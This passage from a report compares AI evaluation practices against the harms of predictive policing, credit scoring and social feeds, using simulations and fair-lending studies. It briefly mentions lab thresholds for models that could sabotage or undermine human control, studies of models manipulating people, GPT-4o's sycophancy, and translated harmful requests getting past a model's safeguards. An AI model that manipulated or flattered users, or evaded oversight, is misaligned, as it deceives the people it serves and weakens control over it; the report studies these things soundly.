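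*Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) attributes this pattern to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions or tasks, which it says measure immediate outputs well but longer-term results poorly. For example, a benchmark can measure whether a credit score correctly predicts missed payments, but it is poorly suited to measuring whether families in a neighbourhood own fewer homes ten years later, which depends on what lenders do with the score. *Reality Check* is a position paper and argues for this explanation more than it tests it, but the counts by Rismani and colleagues are consistent with it.

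The review's search covered papers published up to August 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on testing chatbots. The review also shows which measures are available, but companies may use only a few of them or have their own. It is therefore better evidence of what an evaluator could have flagged than of what an ordinary evaluation would have flagged.

### What dangerous-capability evaluations cover

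The leading laboratories' dangerous-capability evaluations cover a much shorter list of harms. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets four thresholds. Two concern known and novel chemical and biological weapons. The third covers AI systems that are heavily relied on and could carry out sabotage. The fourth covers systems that could automate or greatly speed up research in fields such as weapons, energy and AI. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and models that might undermine human control.

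The laboratories differ most on persuasion. OpenAI has dropped it, and none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers it, although the company runs tests on influence campaigns. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if the model could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company calls the threshold "exploratory" and says research on the subject is at an early stage.

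Testing for manipulation requires human participants. In a study described by Google DeepMind (2026), researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned them to a comparison group without AI or to one of two groups in which a model steered them, explicitly or not. Afterwards they measured participants' attitudes again, along with their behaviour. The researchers wanted to know how well manipulation worked and how readily the model tried it. This comes closer to studying an effect on users than most capability tests do.

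Neither PredPol nor the FICO score could help anyone build a weapon, break into a computer or automate AI research, and neither could deceive its operators. A dangerous-capability evaluation would therefore have missed the alleged harms of both, even if the testers had done everything right. It would have correctly found no dangerous capability, and people could easily have taken that as reassurance about harms it had not tested for.

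Recommender feeds are harder to judge because Google DeepMind's framework includes a manipulation category. That category covers misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a model to manipulate people as it interacts with them. Facebook's ranking system wrote no messages and wasn't designed to promote particular beliefs. Critics say that it changed beliefs and behaviour as a side effect of ranking posts to get clicks and comments. In Myanmar, however, people did post hatred on purpose, so an evaluator who thought of the feed as a propagandist's tool might have tested how far such posts would spread. A dangerous-capability evaluation could therefore have flagged this part of the harm under a generous reading of Google DeepMind's framework, but would have missed it under the other two. Even this partial success may owe something to hindsight, since the category came after years of public argument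 about manipulation on social media.

OpenAI's criteria for adding new risks would not have helped much to catch these harms. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability has to meet all five criteria. Unfair lending fails because lenders discriminated long before credit scores, and because the damage is gradual and at least partly reversible. Heavy policing of particular neighbourhoods was not new either. The violence in Myanmar comes closest to meeting the criteria, since it killed thousands of people and death can't be reversed. But in 2006 nobody could easily have measured a news feed's contribution to a future atrocity, and the risk was not new, since radio had already carried incitement across all of Rwanda in 1994.

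The laboratories built their tests for catastrophes, which is a good defence against the charge that the tests are deficient. A test of whether a model can help with pathogens is no worse because it doesn't cover mortgages. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for dangers such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and says that its usage rules and its research on societal impacts address other concerns. Google DeepMind describes its framework as an addition to the company's other safety practices. Separate American laws already banned racial discrimination in lending before the FICO score existed. Testing for every social problem could also take experts away from the dangers that only they can assess.

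This explains why the tests miss slow harms, but someone else still has to look for them. The frameworks specify thresholds, required evidence and who must approve a release, but they give no comparable detail about how the companies' other practices would stop a product that slowly damaged public debate. Their scope also matters for legislation because, according to GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has since published a separate document explaining how its practices line up with the Californian law and the European code of practice, and it still treats its own framework as the foundation. If lawmakers copy a laboratory's list of risks along with its methods, the law may also omit a harm that the laboratory left out for sensible reasons.

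### Red teaming with a fixed list

Testers can improvise, which should make red teaming more flexible, but much of it now takes place inside benchmarks that give the attacker a fixed list of harmful behaviours to provoke. Automated attackers find more of these behaviours than people do, at lower cost, and some researchers have concluded that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad, an independent researcher, argues that this conclusion confuses searching a list thoroughly with noticing that something is missing from it.

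Suppose a benchmark lists 100 harms and a system can cause all of them plus one more. A weak attacker finds 60 and a strong one finds all 100. More computing power won't reveal the last harm, because the benchmark can't recognise it. The strong attacker's perfect score may even make people more confident that no harms remain. OpenAI had a gap of this kind in its testing in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o without a specific test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them.

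Gaikwad offers two precedents from other fields. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by their mathematics. In 1993 the computer scientist Ross Anderson studied cash machine fraud and found that criminals exploited faulty implementations and careless human procedures, and almost never broke the mathematics. Later, researchers with backgrounds that the original community lacked found ways to work out a secret key from how long a calculation took or how much power it used.

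The medical precedent is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated the device mostly on light-skinned people, and the calibration was sound for the people it included. A 2020 study found that Black patients were nearly three times as likely as white patients to have dangerously low oxygen that the device showed as normal. Researchers had documented the problem years earlier without prompting a fix, so the harm was partly a failure to act on what was already known.

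Gaikwad also ran a small experiment, giving a small open model from Meta 75 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, in English and in machine translations into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers to the 75 English requests and 35 to the 375 translated ones. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance, but another model labelled the answers as safe or unsafe, and no native speakers checked them. The experiment changed only the language and kept the same list of harms, so it shows that a test can miss familiar harms in unfamiliar settings. It doesn't test the claim about missing categories, which rests on Gaikwad's reasoning and the historical examples.

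The choice of testers matters most when deciding which harms to test for. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) compares today's red teams with early social media moderation. Platforms first asked their own engineers and other employees to judge what was harmful, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies have also had to draw up their own lists of harms. When OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to test GPT-4, most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Employees may also find it hard to refuse an assignment or raise concerns publicly. The paper is an essay based on the researchers' earlier work, not a new study of red teams, so it can't show how much a different team would find.

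The choice of testers would have affected what they looked for in the three cases. Security engineers testing PredPol would probably have tried to distort its map with false crime reports. They might also have looked for tricks that raise a bad borrower's credit score and for ways to push spam to the top of News Feed. These weaknesses are real, but they all involve outsiders attacking the system. A criminologist or a resident of a heavily patrolled street would have been more likely to ask where the crime data came from, and a fair-lending lawyer would have asked who gets refused credit.

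It would be fairer to choose testers by a rule fixed in advance than to pick those people because we know about the later controversy. The rule could be to include some of the people a system makes decisions about and someone who studies the institution that will use it. That rule would have included the resident and the criminologist. It works less well for a product like News Feed, which affected almost everyone, since a company can't recruit testers from every country and community that might use it.

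Better testers can add a harm to the list, but they may not be able to demonstrate it. A resident could warn of a feedback loop, but to find out whether one would develop, and how quickly, someone would have to run the software repeatedly and feed each day's patrol results back into it.

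## Simulations: predictive policing

Outsiders can simulate PredPol because its founders published their forecasting method, which they borrowed from the study of earthquakes. The software divides a city into small squares and estimates a crime rate for each one. Part of the estimate is a steady background rate. The rest works like aftershocks: each recorded crime raises the forecast for its square, and the increase fades over the following days. The reasoning is that burglars return to places they know and that one gang attack often provokes another. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give the forecast for a square at time t as

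μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the background rate, the sum runs over past crimes in the square at times tᵢ, θ is the average number of further crimes each one sets off, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades. The squares with the highest forecasts become the boxes on the patrol map. The only inputs are the type, place and time of past crimes, so the calculation does not use race directly.

Chicago's Strategic Subject List ranked people instead of places. In 2013 the city's police listed about 400 people they considered most at risk of involvement in violent crime, based partly on arrest records, and referred them to local commanders. A commander visited one of them, Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old with no record of violence, at his home and warned him not to commit any further crimes. When a forecast about a place is wrong, police patrol a quiet street, which is much less intrusive.

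### The Oakland test

McDaniel's story opens *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), the best-known test of PredPol's method. Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crime, which is usually impossible for a single city because nobody has a full count of the crimes that police never hear about. Drug use is a partial exception, since people report it in a large national health survey. Lum and Isaac built a synthetic population, a set of imaginary residents with the same make-up as the real population of Oakland, California, and used the survey's 2011 results to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of the city.

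The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but neighbourhoods in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were poor and non-white, had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas. Lum and Isaac ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police's drug-crime records for every day of 2011 and counted how often it picked each square of the city. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although the three groups used drugs at similar rates. It would also have targeted low-income households disproportionately.

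This first run assumed that extra patrols would not uncover extra crime. In a second run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever the algorithm sent police, and fed the new total into the next day's forecast. The gap between forecasts for targeted and untargeted squares grew wider than in the first run.

The survey is an imperfect measure because it is national and places drug users at home, whereas some people buy and use drugs elsewhere. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum and Isaac reply that most drug use happens indoors and that about 65% of the recorded incidents concerned possession, not dealing. A police commander might still answer that residents complain about street dealing, which a survey of drug users doesn't measure.

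PredPol replied more directly that it did not forecast drug crime or use arrests as data. Lum and Isaac answered that their records also included incidents without an arrest, and that any set of police records will be uneven because police attention and public reporting are uneven. That is a good reason to be suspicious of the software, but it doesn't establish how skewed the forecasts were for burglary or car theft. The Oakland test shows what the algorithm does with badly skewed records, but it isn't evidence of what happened in any city that bought the product.

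PredPol could have run this test before most of its sales, since Oakland's published crime records go back to 2007 and the company had its own algorithm. The natural response to the result would have been to exclude drug crime, which the company says it did anyway. So the test would probably have confirmed a danger that PredPol had already avoided, without showing whether the other records were safe to use.

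### How a feedback loop grows

Ensign and colleagues modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls, which is simple enough to analyse exactly. Each ball stands for a past crime record, red for district A and black for district B. Every morning the police draw a ball at random, put it back, and send their only patrol to the matching district, so the district with more records is more likely to be patrolled. If the officer finds a crime there, a new ball of that colour goes into the urn.

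Suppose that a day's patrol has a 30% chance of finding a crime in A and a 25% chance in B. Ensign and colleagues define the right outcome as patrols in proportion to crime, so A should get 30/55 of them, or 54.5%. Let p be the share of balls that are red. The officer finds a crime in A with probability 0.30p and in B with probability 0.25(1 − p), so A's share of the new records is

0.30p / (0.30p + 0.25(1 − p))

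The denominator is a weighted average of 0.30 and 0.25. As long as B gets any patrols, that average is below 0.30, so the fraction is larger than p. A therefore has a larger share of the new records than of the old ones, and patrols shift further towards A.

| Share of patrols sent to A | Crimes found in A per 100 days | Crimes found in B per 100 days | A's share of new records | A's share after the correction |
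|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.0 | 12.5 | 54.5% | 54.5% |
| 54.5% | 16.4 | 11.4 | 59.0% | 54.5% |
| 75% | 22.5 | 6.3 | 78.3% | 54.5% |
| 90% | 27.0 | 2.5 | 91.5% | 54.5% |

Even when the share of patrols going to A reaches the correct 54.5%, it keeps rising, because 59% of the new records then come from A. Ensign and colleagues prove that the share eventually reaches 100%, and that the same would happen with rates as close as 11% and 10%.

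The correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols find, and it wouldn't have required the vendor to change the algorithm. Police keep each crime with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the *other* district. If A gets 90% of patrols, they keep a tenth of the 27 crimes found there and nine-tenths of the 2.5 found in B. That leaves 2.7 and 2.25, which is the true ratio of 30 to 25. When Ensign and colleagues filtered the inputs to PredPol's algorithm this way, its forecasts stayed close to the correct split, though they were still noisy.

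A's share can grow very slowly, however, because the old records dilute the new ones. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, then, ignoring chance, A's share takes about three and a half years to reach 54.5% and more than half a million years to reach 90%. Real systems give less weight to old crimes, which makes A's share grow much faster. If each record has a 1% chance of dropping out every day, as in one of Ensign and colleagues' simulations, A's share reaches 90% in about four years.

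The urn model also complicates the charge of racial bias. Patrols eventually concentrate in the district with more crime, even if police used to watch the other one more closely. If the two crime rates are equal, the split of patrols settles at a random value that averages out to the split in the original records. A neighbourhood that police had watched twice as closely for no good reason would therefore get, on average, about twice the patrols indefinitely, so the software would preserve the old bias but, on average, not worsen it.

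All of this assumes that every record comes from a patrol. Calls from the public come in regardless of where officers are, so they weaken the loop. If calls and patrol discoveries have equal weight, and calls match the true crime rates, the urn with rates of 30% and 25% settles at 56.8%, only about two points too high. PredPol's claim that it relied on victims' reports was therefore a serious but incomplete answer to the charge of a runaway loop. Ensign and colleagues found that PredPol's own algorithm still seemed prone to runaway feedback when they gave it both kinds of record. PredPol's answer also depends on victims in different places being equally likely to call the police.

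### Crimes that victims don't report

Crime victims in some districts of Bogotá are less likely to report than those in others. In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) used a survey of about 10,000 residents conducted by the city's chamber of commerce. In the first half of 2014, the share of victims who had reported the crime ranged from 13% in one district to 33% in others. Akpinar and colleagues simulated six years of crime to match the survey, deleted the crimes that victims would not have reported, and trained a model similar to PredPol's on the rest. Each day the model chose the 50 square kilometres it rated most dangerous.

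Residents of Usaquén were the most likely in the city to be victims of crime and the least likely to report it. The model placed only about a fifth as many hot spots there as the true crime figures justified. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it placed 26% too many. A square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as a square in Kennedy to appear on the map. The simulation included no arrests or feedback from patrols, so excluding arrest data would not have helped. A much simpler model, based on a moving average of past crime, made similar errors.

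Dividing the forecasts by each district's reporting rate gave most districts roughly the right number of hot spots, but often put them in the wrong squares, because reporting also varies within a district. Few cities could make even this correction, because the American victim survey publishes results for the whole country and for urban, suburban and rural areas, but not for city districts.

It is also hard to predict who would lose out. Residents of a low-reporting district may get too little protection, while those in a high-reporting one may get too many patrols. American research doesn't show that victims in Black neighbourhoods are generally less likely to call the police. One study that Akpinar and colleagues cite found the highest reporting rate, 44%, for assaults between two Black people. An evaluator who assumed the error always runs in one direction could easily correct the forecasts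 the wrong way.

### Was the software worse than what it replaced?

These simulations compare the software with an ideal in which patrols follow the true distribution of crime. In practice, police departments chose between the software and their existing methods, often "hot spots policing", which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using real crime records from Baltimore. Each method placed either 40 or 400 officers a day for 300 simulated days from January 2019. Every officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there. Only detected crimes, plus reported ones in some runs, went into the next day's data.

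Both methods developed feedback loops. PredPol's algorithm detected the most crime in seven of the eight scenarios, and in five it had the smallest gap between the average shares of police sent to Black and white neighbourhoods. Its bias grew faster on some measures, so it might have done worse over a longer period. In some scenarios the software sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, the opposite of the Oakland result. Semsar and colleagues recommend that authorities simulate a system with their own city's data, and the contrast between the two cities supports this.

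Los Angeles had already compared the software with police analysts in a field trial. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reports that trial and another in Kent, England. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions used maps with 20 boxes each day. Each day's map came from either the algorithm or an analyst, chosen at random, and officers didn't know which. With an average amount of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% under the algorithm's maps and 3.5% under the analysts', but the estimates were too imprecise to show that the algorithm was better.

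Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler later analyzed the arrest records from this trial in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). Brantingham and Mohler were co-founders of PredPol. The three researchers found no significant difference between algorithm days and the trial's other days in the proportions of Black, Latino and white people arrested. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the boxes on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime on those days were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third.

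This is the best field evidence in the software's favour, but it is narrow. It shows no sign that the algorithm made arrests more racially skewed than the analysts did, though both may have reproduced the same skew in the records they used. The trial had no data on stops and searches that ended without an arrest. It was also poorly suited to finding a feedback loop, because the method changed from day to day within one division. A crime recorded on an algorithm day was available to the analyst the next morning, so any loop would have affected both sides of the comparison.

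Other trials suggest that patrols may sometimes generate too few records to create much of a feedback loop. Akpinar and colleagues describe an experiment in Pittsburgh in which about 20,000 patrols produced four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. A randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that forecasting reduced crime.

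### Forecasts that officers ignored

A feedback loop also requires officers to follow the forecasts. Plainfield, New Jersey, paid $20,500 for its first year of PredPol, but its officers apparently did not follow them. The news outlet The Markup obtained forecasts made for the town between February and December 2018, along with crime reports and patrol logs. Officers had entered only 129 of 23,760 forecast boxes during the relevant shift, and the department said that even those visits were coincidences.

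The Markup set those visits aside and checked the other 23,631 forecasts against crime reports. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the right type, place and shift, a success rate below 0.5%, according to The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023). That rate makes the software look worse than it was, because Plainfield recorded only 336 crimes of the relevant types in the period. If each had matched one forecast, flawless software would have scored about 1.4%. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the forecasts anticipated, which was 34 of 336, or 10%, according to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023). That is still poor, and PredPol could have discovered it before the sale by withholding a few months of the town's old crime records and testing whether the software could forecast them.

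The same outlet had earlier examined real PredPol forecasts for 38 American jurisdictions. The forecasts fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more low-income, Black and Latino residents. In the 11 places that supplied arrest data, however, arrest rates in forecast areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime there that day, so these records don't show the extra arrests that critics feared. Here too, a check for unequal targeting before launch would have needed only a few weeks of trial forecasts and a census map.

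Chicago police did use the predictions, but not quite as planned. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared people on the 2013 list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting, but they were more likely to be arrested for one. Saunders and colleagues suggest that officers may have used the list to find suspects after shootings. Checking the list's accuracy before launch could not have found that harm, because it came from how officers used the names.

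### Should police use these forecasts at all?

*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that a prediction system is also a policy intervention, and Chicago's experience fits that argument. Adopting such a system changes how staff make decisions, and those decisions affect people whether or not the predictions are accurate. An evaluator should therefore compare outcomes with and without the system, including what the same money could do if spent differently. Newark, New Jersey, illustrates some alternatives. Analysts there forecast where serious assaults were likely and noticed that many happened on vacant lots. A housing organisation used the results to decide which lots to build on, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

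Repairing the forecast may also not be enough, because it is only one part of a policy. In a preliminary draft, *Police Officers Neglect Data Selection in Crime Predictions*, González, De Martini and colleagues (2025) asked 182 Colombian police captains which of two fictitious neighbourhoods had more crime, given the number of reports and the share of crimes that residents reported. The captains were right 77% of the time when the raw number of reports pointed to the correct answer, but 41% when they had to adjust for reporting rates. Advice from an algorithm that made the adjustment did not improve their average accuracy. Captains who already adjusted correctly followed the advice, while those who needed it overrode it.

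Some objections would remain even if the forecasts were accurate, even-handed and properly used. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, asks readers to imagine that COMPAS, a score that some American courts use to predict reoffending, had shown no racial disparity. People could still object to jailing defendants for crimes they might commit, or to a score that defendants can't understand or challenge. A measure of unequal error compares groups, so it can't show whether the state is treating all of them wrongly. It may even do harm if officials treat a good result as permission to use the system.

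Narayanan's example is detention before trial. The objection applies less strongly to patrol maps, because nobody goes to jail when a box appears on a map, and police have to patrol somewhere. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police with an accurate forecast would be negligent if they ignored it for fear of bias. The objection applies much more to Chicago's list, which singled out people like McDaniel for things they had not done. Of today's practices, the European data-protection assessment comes closest to raising the objection, because the organisation must justify its plan as necessary and proportionate. But a police force that wants the software is unlikely to conclude that it shouldn't have it. Narayanan thinks such questions of values belong in democratic politics, and no test can settle them.

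### Law and police use in 2026

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover forecasts about places. It also allows tools that support a human assessment based on objective facts linked to a crime, so whether it covered a list like Chicago's would depend on how police used the list. In the United States, most decisions have been local. Chicago dropped its list, and Santa Cruz, California, an early PredPol customer, banned predictive policing in 2020.

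PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, and in 2023 Wired reported that it would close at the end of that year. SoundThinking, the company behind the gunshot detector ShotSpotter, hired Geolitica's engineers and moved its customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking said it had not bought the crime-prediction code. It had acquired HunchLab, a rival forecasting product, in 2018. Predictive policing continues without its best-known brand. Semsar and colleagues describe Baltimore's police as using more AI tools than before, without prior study of how they might behave there over time.

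### Ratings

The harms to rate are the unequal targeting of poor and minority neighbourhoods and the feedback loop that can follow. Simulation takes fewer resources than any other way of looking for them in advance, but it is not a routine part of any of the four practices, so somebody would have run one only if they already suspected a problem with the records.

| Practice | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
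| Red teaming | Could have flagged | A team that included a criminologist could have run something like the Oakland test, but a team of security engineers probably wouldn't have. |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Would have missed | Forecasting burglaries gives nobody the means to cause a catastrophe. |
| Staged release | Could have flagged | The Los Angeles trial was close to a staged release and did not find the harm. Comparing the boxes with a census map would have shown unequal targeting, but finding a loop would have required separate records for each method and perhaps years of data. |
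| Impact assessment | Could have flagged | The Canadian form asks where the data come from. "Crime reports" is a truthful answer, and it becomes a warning only if the official knows how unevenly police and victims record crime. |

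## Statistical tests on loan records: credit scoring

A police department could buy PredPol without testing it, but American lenders have long been liable for discrimination under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which covers all credit. For most of that time, regulators have recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule disadvantages one group and the lender lacks a sufficient business reason for it. Credit scores don't use race, so most of the argument about them concerns disparate impact.

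Lenders built up testing programmes in response. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes these as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness work in practice. Because banks and regulators keep most of what happens inside the programmes confidential, the researchers interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about it.

### What lenders check before using a score

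The first check, predictive validation, measures accuracy. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007) describes the usual method. A model builder takes a large sample of credit records from one date, calculates each person's score, and then checks the same people's records a year or two later to see who fell seriously behind on payments. If the score works, the share of people who fell behind drops steadily as the score rises. Because this test needs only old records, a builder can run it before any lender uses the score.

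Staff then review each of the model's inputs, asking whether it has a sensible connection to repayment and whether it is so closely correlated with race or sex that it could stand in for them. Some institutions keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs, and modellers are not allowed to use anything on the red list.

Many lenders also compare outcomes between groups for the models that matter most to customers, such as those that approve loans or set prices. Mortgage lenders can use the race that applicants report. For most other loans, testers estimate race from surname and address, using a statistical method that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, described in a white paper.

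Suppose a lender tries a new score on 10,000 old applications, 8,000 from white people and 2,000 from Black people. The ratio in the last column is the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate.

| | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Ratio of approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| New score | 5,600 (70%) | 1,000 (50%) | 71% |
| Alternative with one input removed | 5,520 (69%) | 1,120 (56%) | 81% |

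The new score fails the four-fifths rule used in hiring, and the alternative just passes. The lender now has to decide whether the alternative is accurate enough. Suppose it separates good borrowers from bad ones 1% less well. A few of Black and colleagues' interviewees described firms that build thousands of candidate models and pick the least unequal one that performs within 1–2% of the best. Such a firm would switch to the alternative. Other firms accept no loss of accuracy and would keep the new score. Most firms relied on a cruder search, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model, but several interviewees thought this no longer worked for complex models.

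The ratio can also understate disparities when a lender approves most applicants. A lender that approves 98% of white applicants and 90% of Black applicants has a high ratio of 92%, even though it refuses Black applicants five times as often. The interviewees said that regulators had never set a minimum ratio for lending, and practice varies considerably. One institution compares the default rates that a model predicts for each group with the group's past rates. It treats the model as low risk if the model doesn't widen the historical gap between groups. By that standard, the 71% ratio in the example might be acceptable.

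### Scores by race

For a long time, nobody could directly compare credit scores with race on a national scale, because credit bureaus don't record race and most lenders couldn't ask about it. For a study that Congress ordered in 2003, Federal Reserve Board staff matched the credit records of 301,536 anonymous people with demographic information from the Social Security Administration.

The staff put the scores on a scale from 1 to 100, with the median person at 50. The average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. Differences in age, sex, marital status and neighbourhood accounted for more than half of the gap between white and Black people and about three-quarters of the gap between white and Hispanic people. The neighbourhood data included an estimate of income based on where people lived. The staff had no data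 on wealth or employment history, which might have explained more of the gaps.

The researchers then looked at people's accounts over the next 18 months. In every group, people with higher scores were less likely to fall seriously behind. Black borrowers fell behind more often than other borrowers with the same score, so the scores did not, on average, overstate their risk. Recent immigrants fell behind less often than their scores implied.

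The staff also tested whether any input to a credit score was standing in for race. They built their own model from the 19 most useful of 312 facts about each person's credit record, then recalculated the weights using data from people of only one race. An input that predicted default only because it stood in for race should have lost most of its weight, but the scores hardly changed. The same test for age did find a problem, because the length of someone's credit history partly stood in for their age. But the length of credit history also predicted repayment among people of the same age, so deleting it would have made the model worse at predicting default.

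A company launching a score in 1989 would have found the reassuring part of these results through ordinary validation. Measuring the racial gap would have taken more effort, because only a federal agency could have arranged the match with Social Security records. But a company could have estimated the gap from the racial make-up of people's neighbourhoods, as earlier researchers had done. It would then have had to decide what the gap meant. A lender can defend unequal approvals by showing that the groups' default rates differ, and the Fed's results would mostly have supported that defence.

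About 17% of people in the sample had too little active credit to receive one of the two commercial scores, so a comparison of average scores leaves them out.

### Less accurate scores for people with thin files

A score can be right about a group on average and still be bad at telling its members apart. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, looked for this in the credit records of 50 million people. They measured accuracy as the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who repays above a randomly chosen one who defaults. Random ranking would get 50%. A widely used score did 7–9% worse on this measure for minority or low-income mortgage applicants than for other applicants.

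Lenders never find out whether the people they refuse would have repaid, which makes accuracy hard to measure. Blattner and Nelson addressed this by checking how refused applicants handled other debts, such as car loans. Among people who did get mortgages, trouble with other loans predicted trouble with the mortgage well.

Blattner and Nelson tried to narrow the accuracy gap by improving the model. They trained separate models for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight, and used machine learning on hundreds of features, but the gap stayed about the same. Differences in the credit files explained roughly half of it. Some people, for example, have few past loans, or only one type, so there is little to learn from. Records can also be one-sided. According to the New York regulator's *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), payday lenders don't usually tell credit bureaus when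 a customer repays, but credit reports often show the loans that customers fail to repay.

A noisy score hurts good borrowers from a group with a low average, because the lender can't pick them out. It refuses them, so they build up no record of repayment and their credit files stay thin. This feedback loop is slower than the one in policing. Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect of noise with a model of a mortgage lender's decisions. If scores were equally precise for everyone, the gap in approval rates would shrink by about half, and nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would be loans that had been inefficient to refuse. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, including a bell-shaped distribution of borrowers' risk.

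A builder could have found the difference in accuracy between groups before launch, since the comparison takes little more than the validation sample and a label for each person's group. The ratio of approval rates wouldn't have revealed it. Searching for a less discriminatory model wouldn't have helped much, because no model trained on the same files would have been much better.

### New models and loan prices

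Replacing an older model with a more powerful one can also change who benefits. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, compared the default predictions a hypothetical lender would make using traditional statistical models and using machine learning. According to their VoxEU column, they used data on about 10 million American mortgages made between 2009 and 2013. One of the machine learning models was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Such a model may find real patterns in how people repay, but it may also infer someone's race from a combination of other facts.

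Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change in models. According to a FinRegLab summary of the research, the better predictions would probably raise approvals in every group, but average prices could rise for Black and Hispanic borrowers. A lender that looked only at approvals might therefore have missed the possible price increases. The experiment used existing loans and a hypothetical lender, but a real lender could have run much the same comparison on its own mortgages before switching models.

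Lenders can also charge unequal prices when the measure of risk is not at fault. This is normally hard to show, because a lender can always say that it knew something about a borrower that the researcher didn't. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2019), in *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era*, avoided this problem by studying mortgages bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies guarantee lenders against default on these mortgages and set their charge using a grid of credit scores and loan-to-value ratios (the size of the loan relative to the price of the house). Two loans in the same cell therefore carry the same credit risk for the lender. If their interest rates differ, the lender has some other reason, such as a guess that one borrower is less likely to shop around.

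Within cells, Latino and Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.079 percentage points higher on home purchase loans and 0.036 points higher on refinancing. On a $300,000 loan, the larger gap comes to about $237 in the first year. The 2019 working paper estimated the total cost at $765 million a year and reported that online lenders using algorithms discriminated about 40% less than face-to-face lenders. In the published version, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) gave a total of over $450 million a year. They also found that online lenders' gaps were similar to other lenders' on loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and smaller only on some government-insured loans. The published results therefore give weaker support than the working paper did to the idea that algorithms price mortgages more fairly than people do.

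Validating a credit score would not have found this harm, because it comes from what lenders add to the price afterwards. But an algorithmic lender could have found it before launch by running last year's applications through the new pricing software and comparing the quotes within each cell. A lender can't test loan officers' pricing this way in advance. The comparison takes the credit score as given, so if the score is itself unfair, the true disparity is larger.

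### How a loan can lower a credit score

All these tests stop at the moment of the decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to borrowers' scores afterwards. They assumed that a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying a loan and falls by 150 after defaulting. If a borrower repays with probability p, the expected change in the score is

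75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

The expected change in a borrower's score is positive only if p, the probability of repayment, is greater than 150/225, or two-thirds. Anyone less likely than that to repay can expect the loan to lower their score.

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. The bank then expects to make money only on borrowers with a better than 80% chance of repaying. A borrower's expected score rises when that chance is above two-thirds, so every loan the bank wants to make also raises the borrower's expected score.

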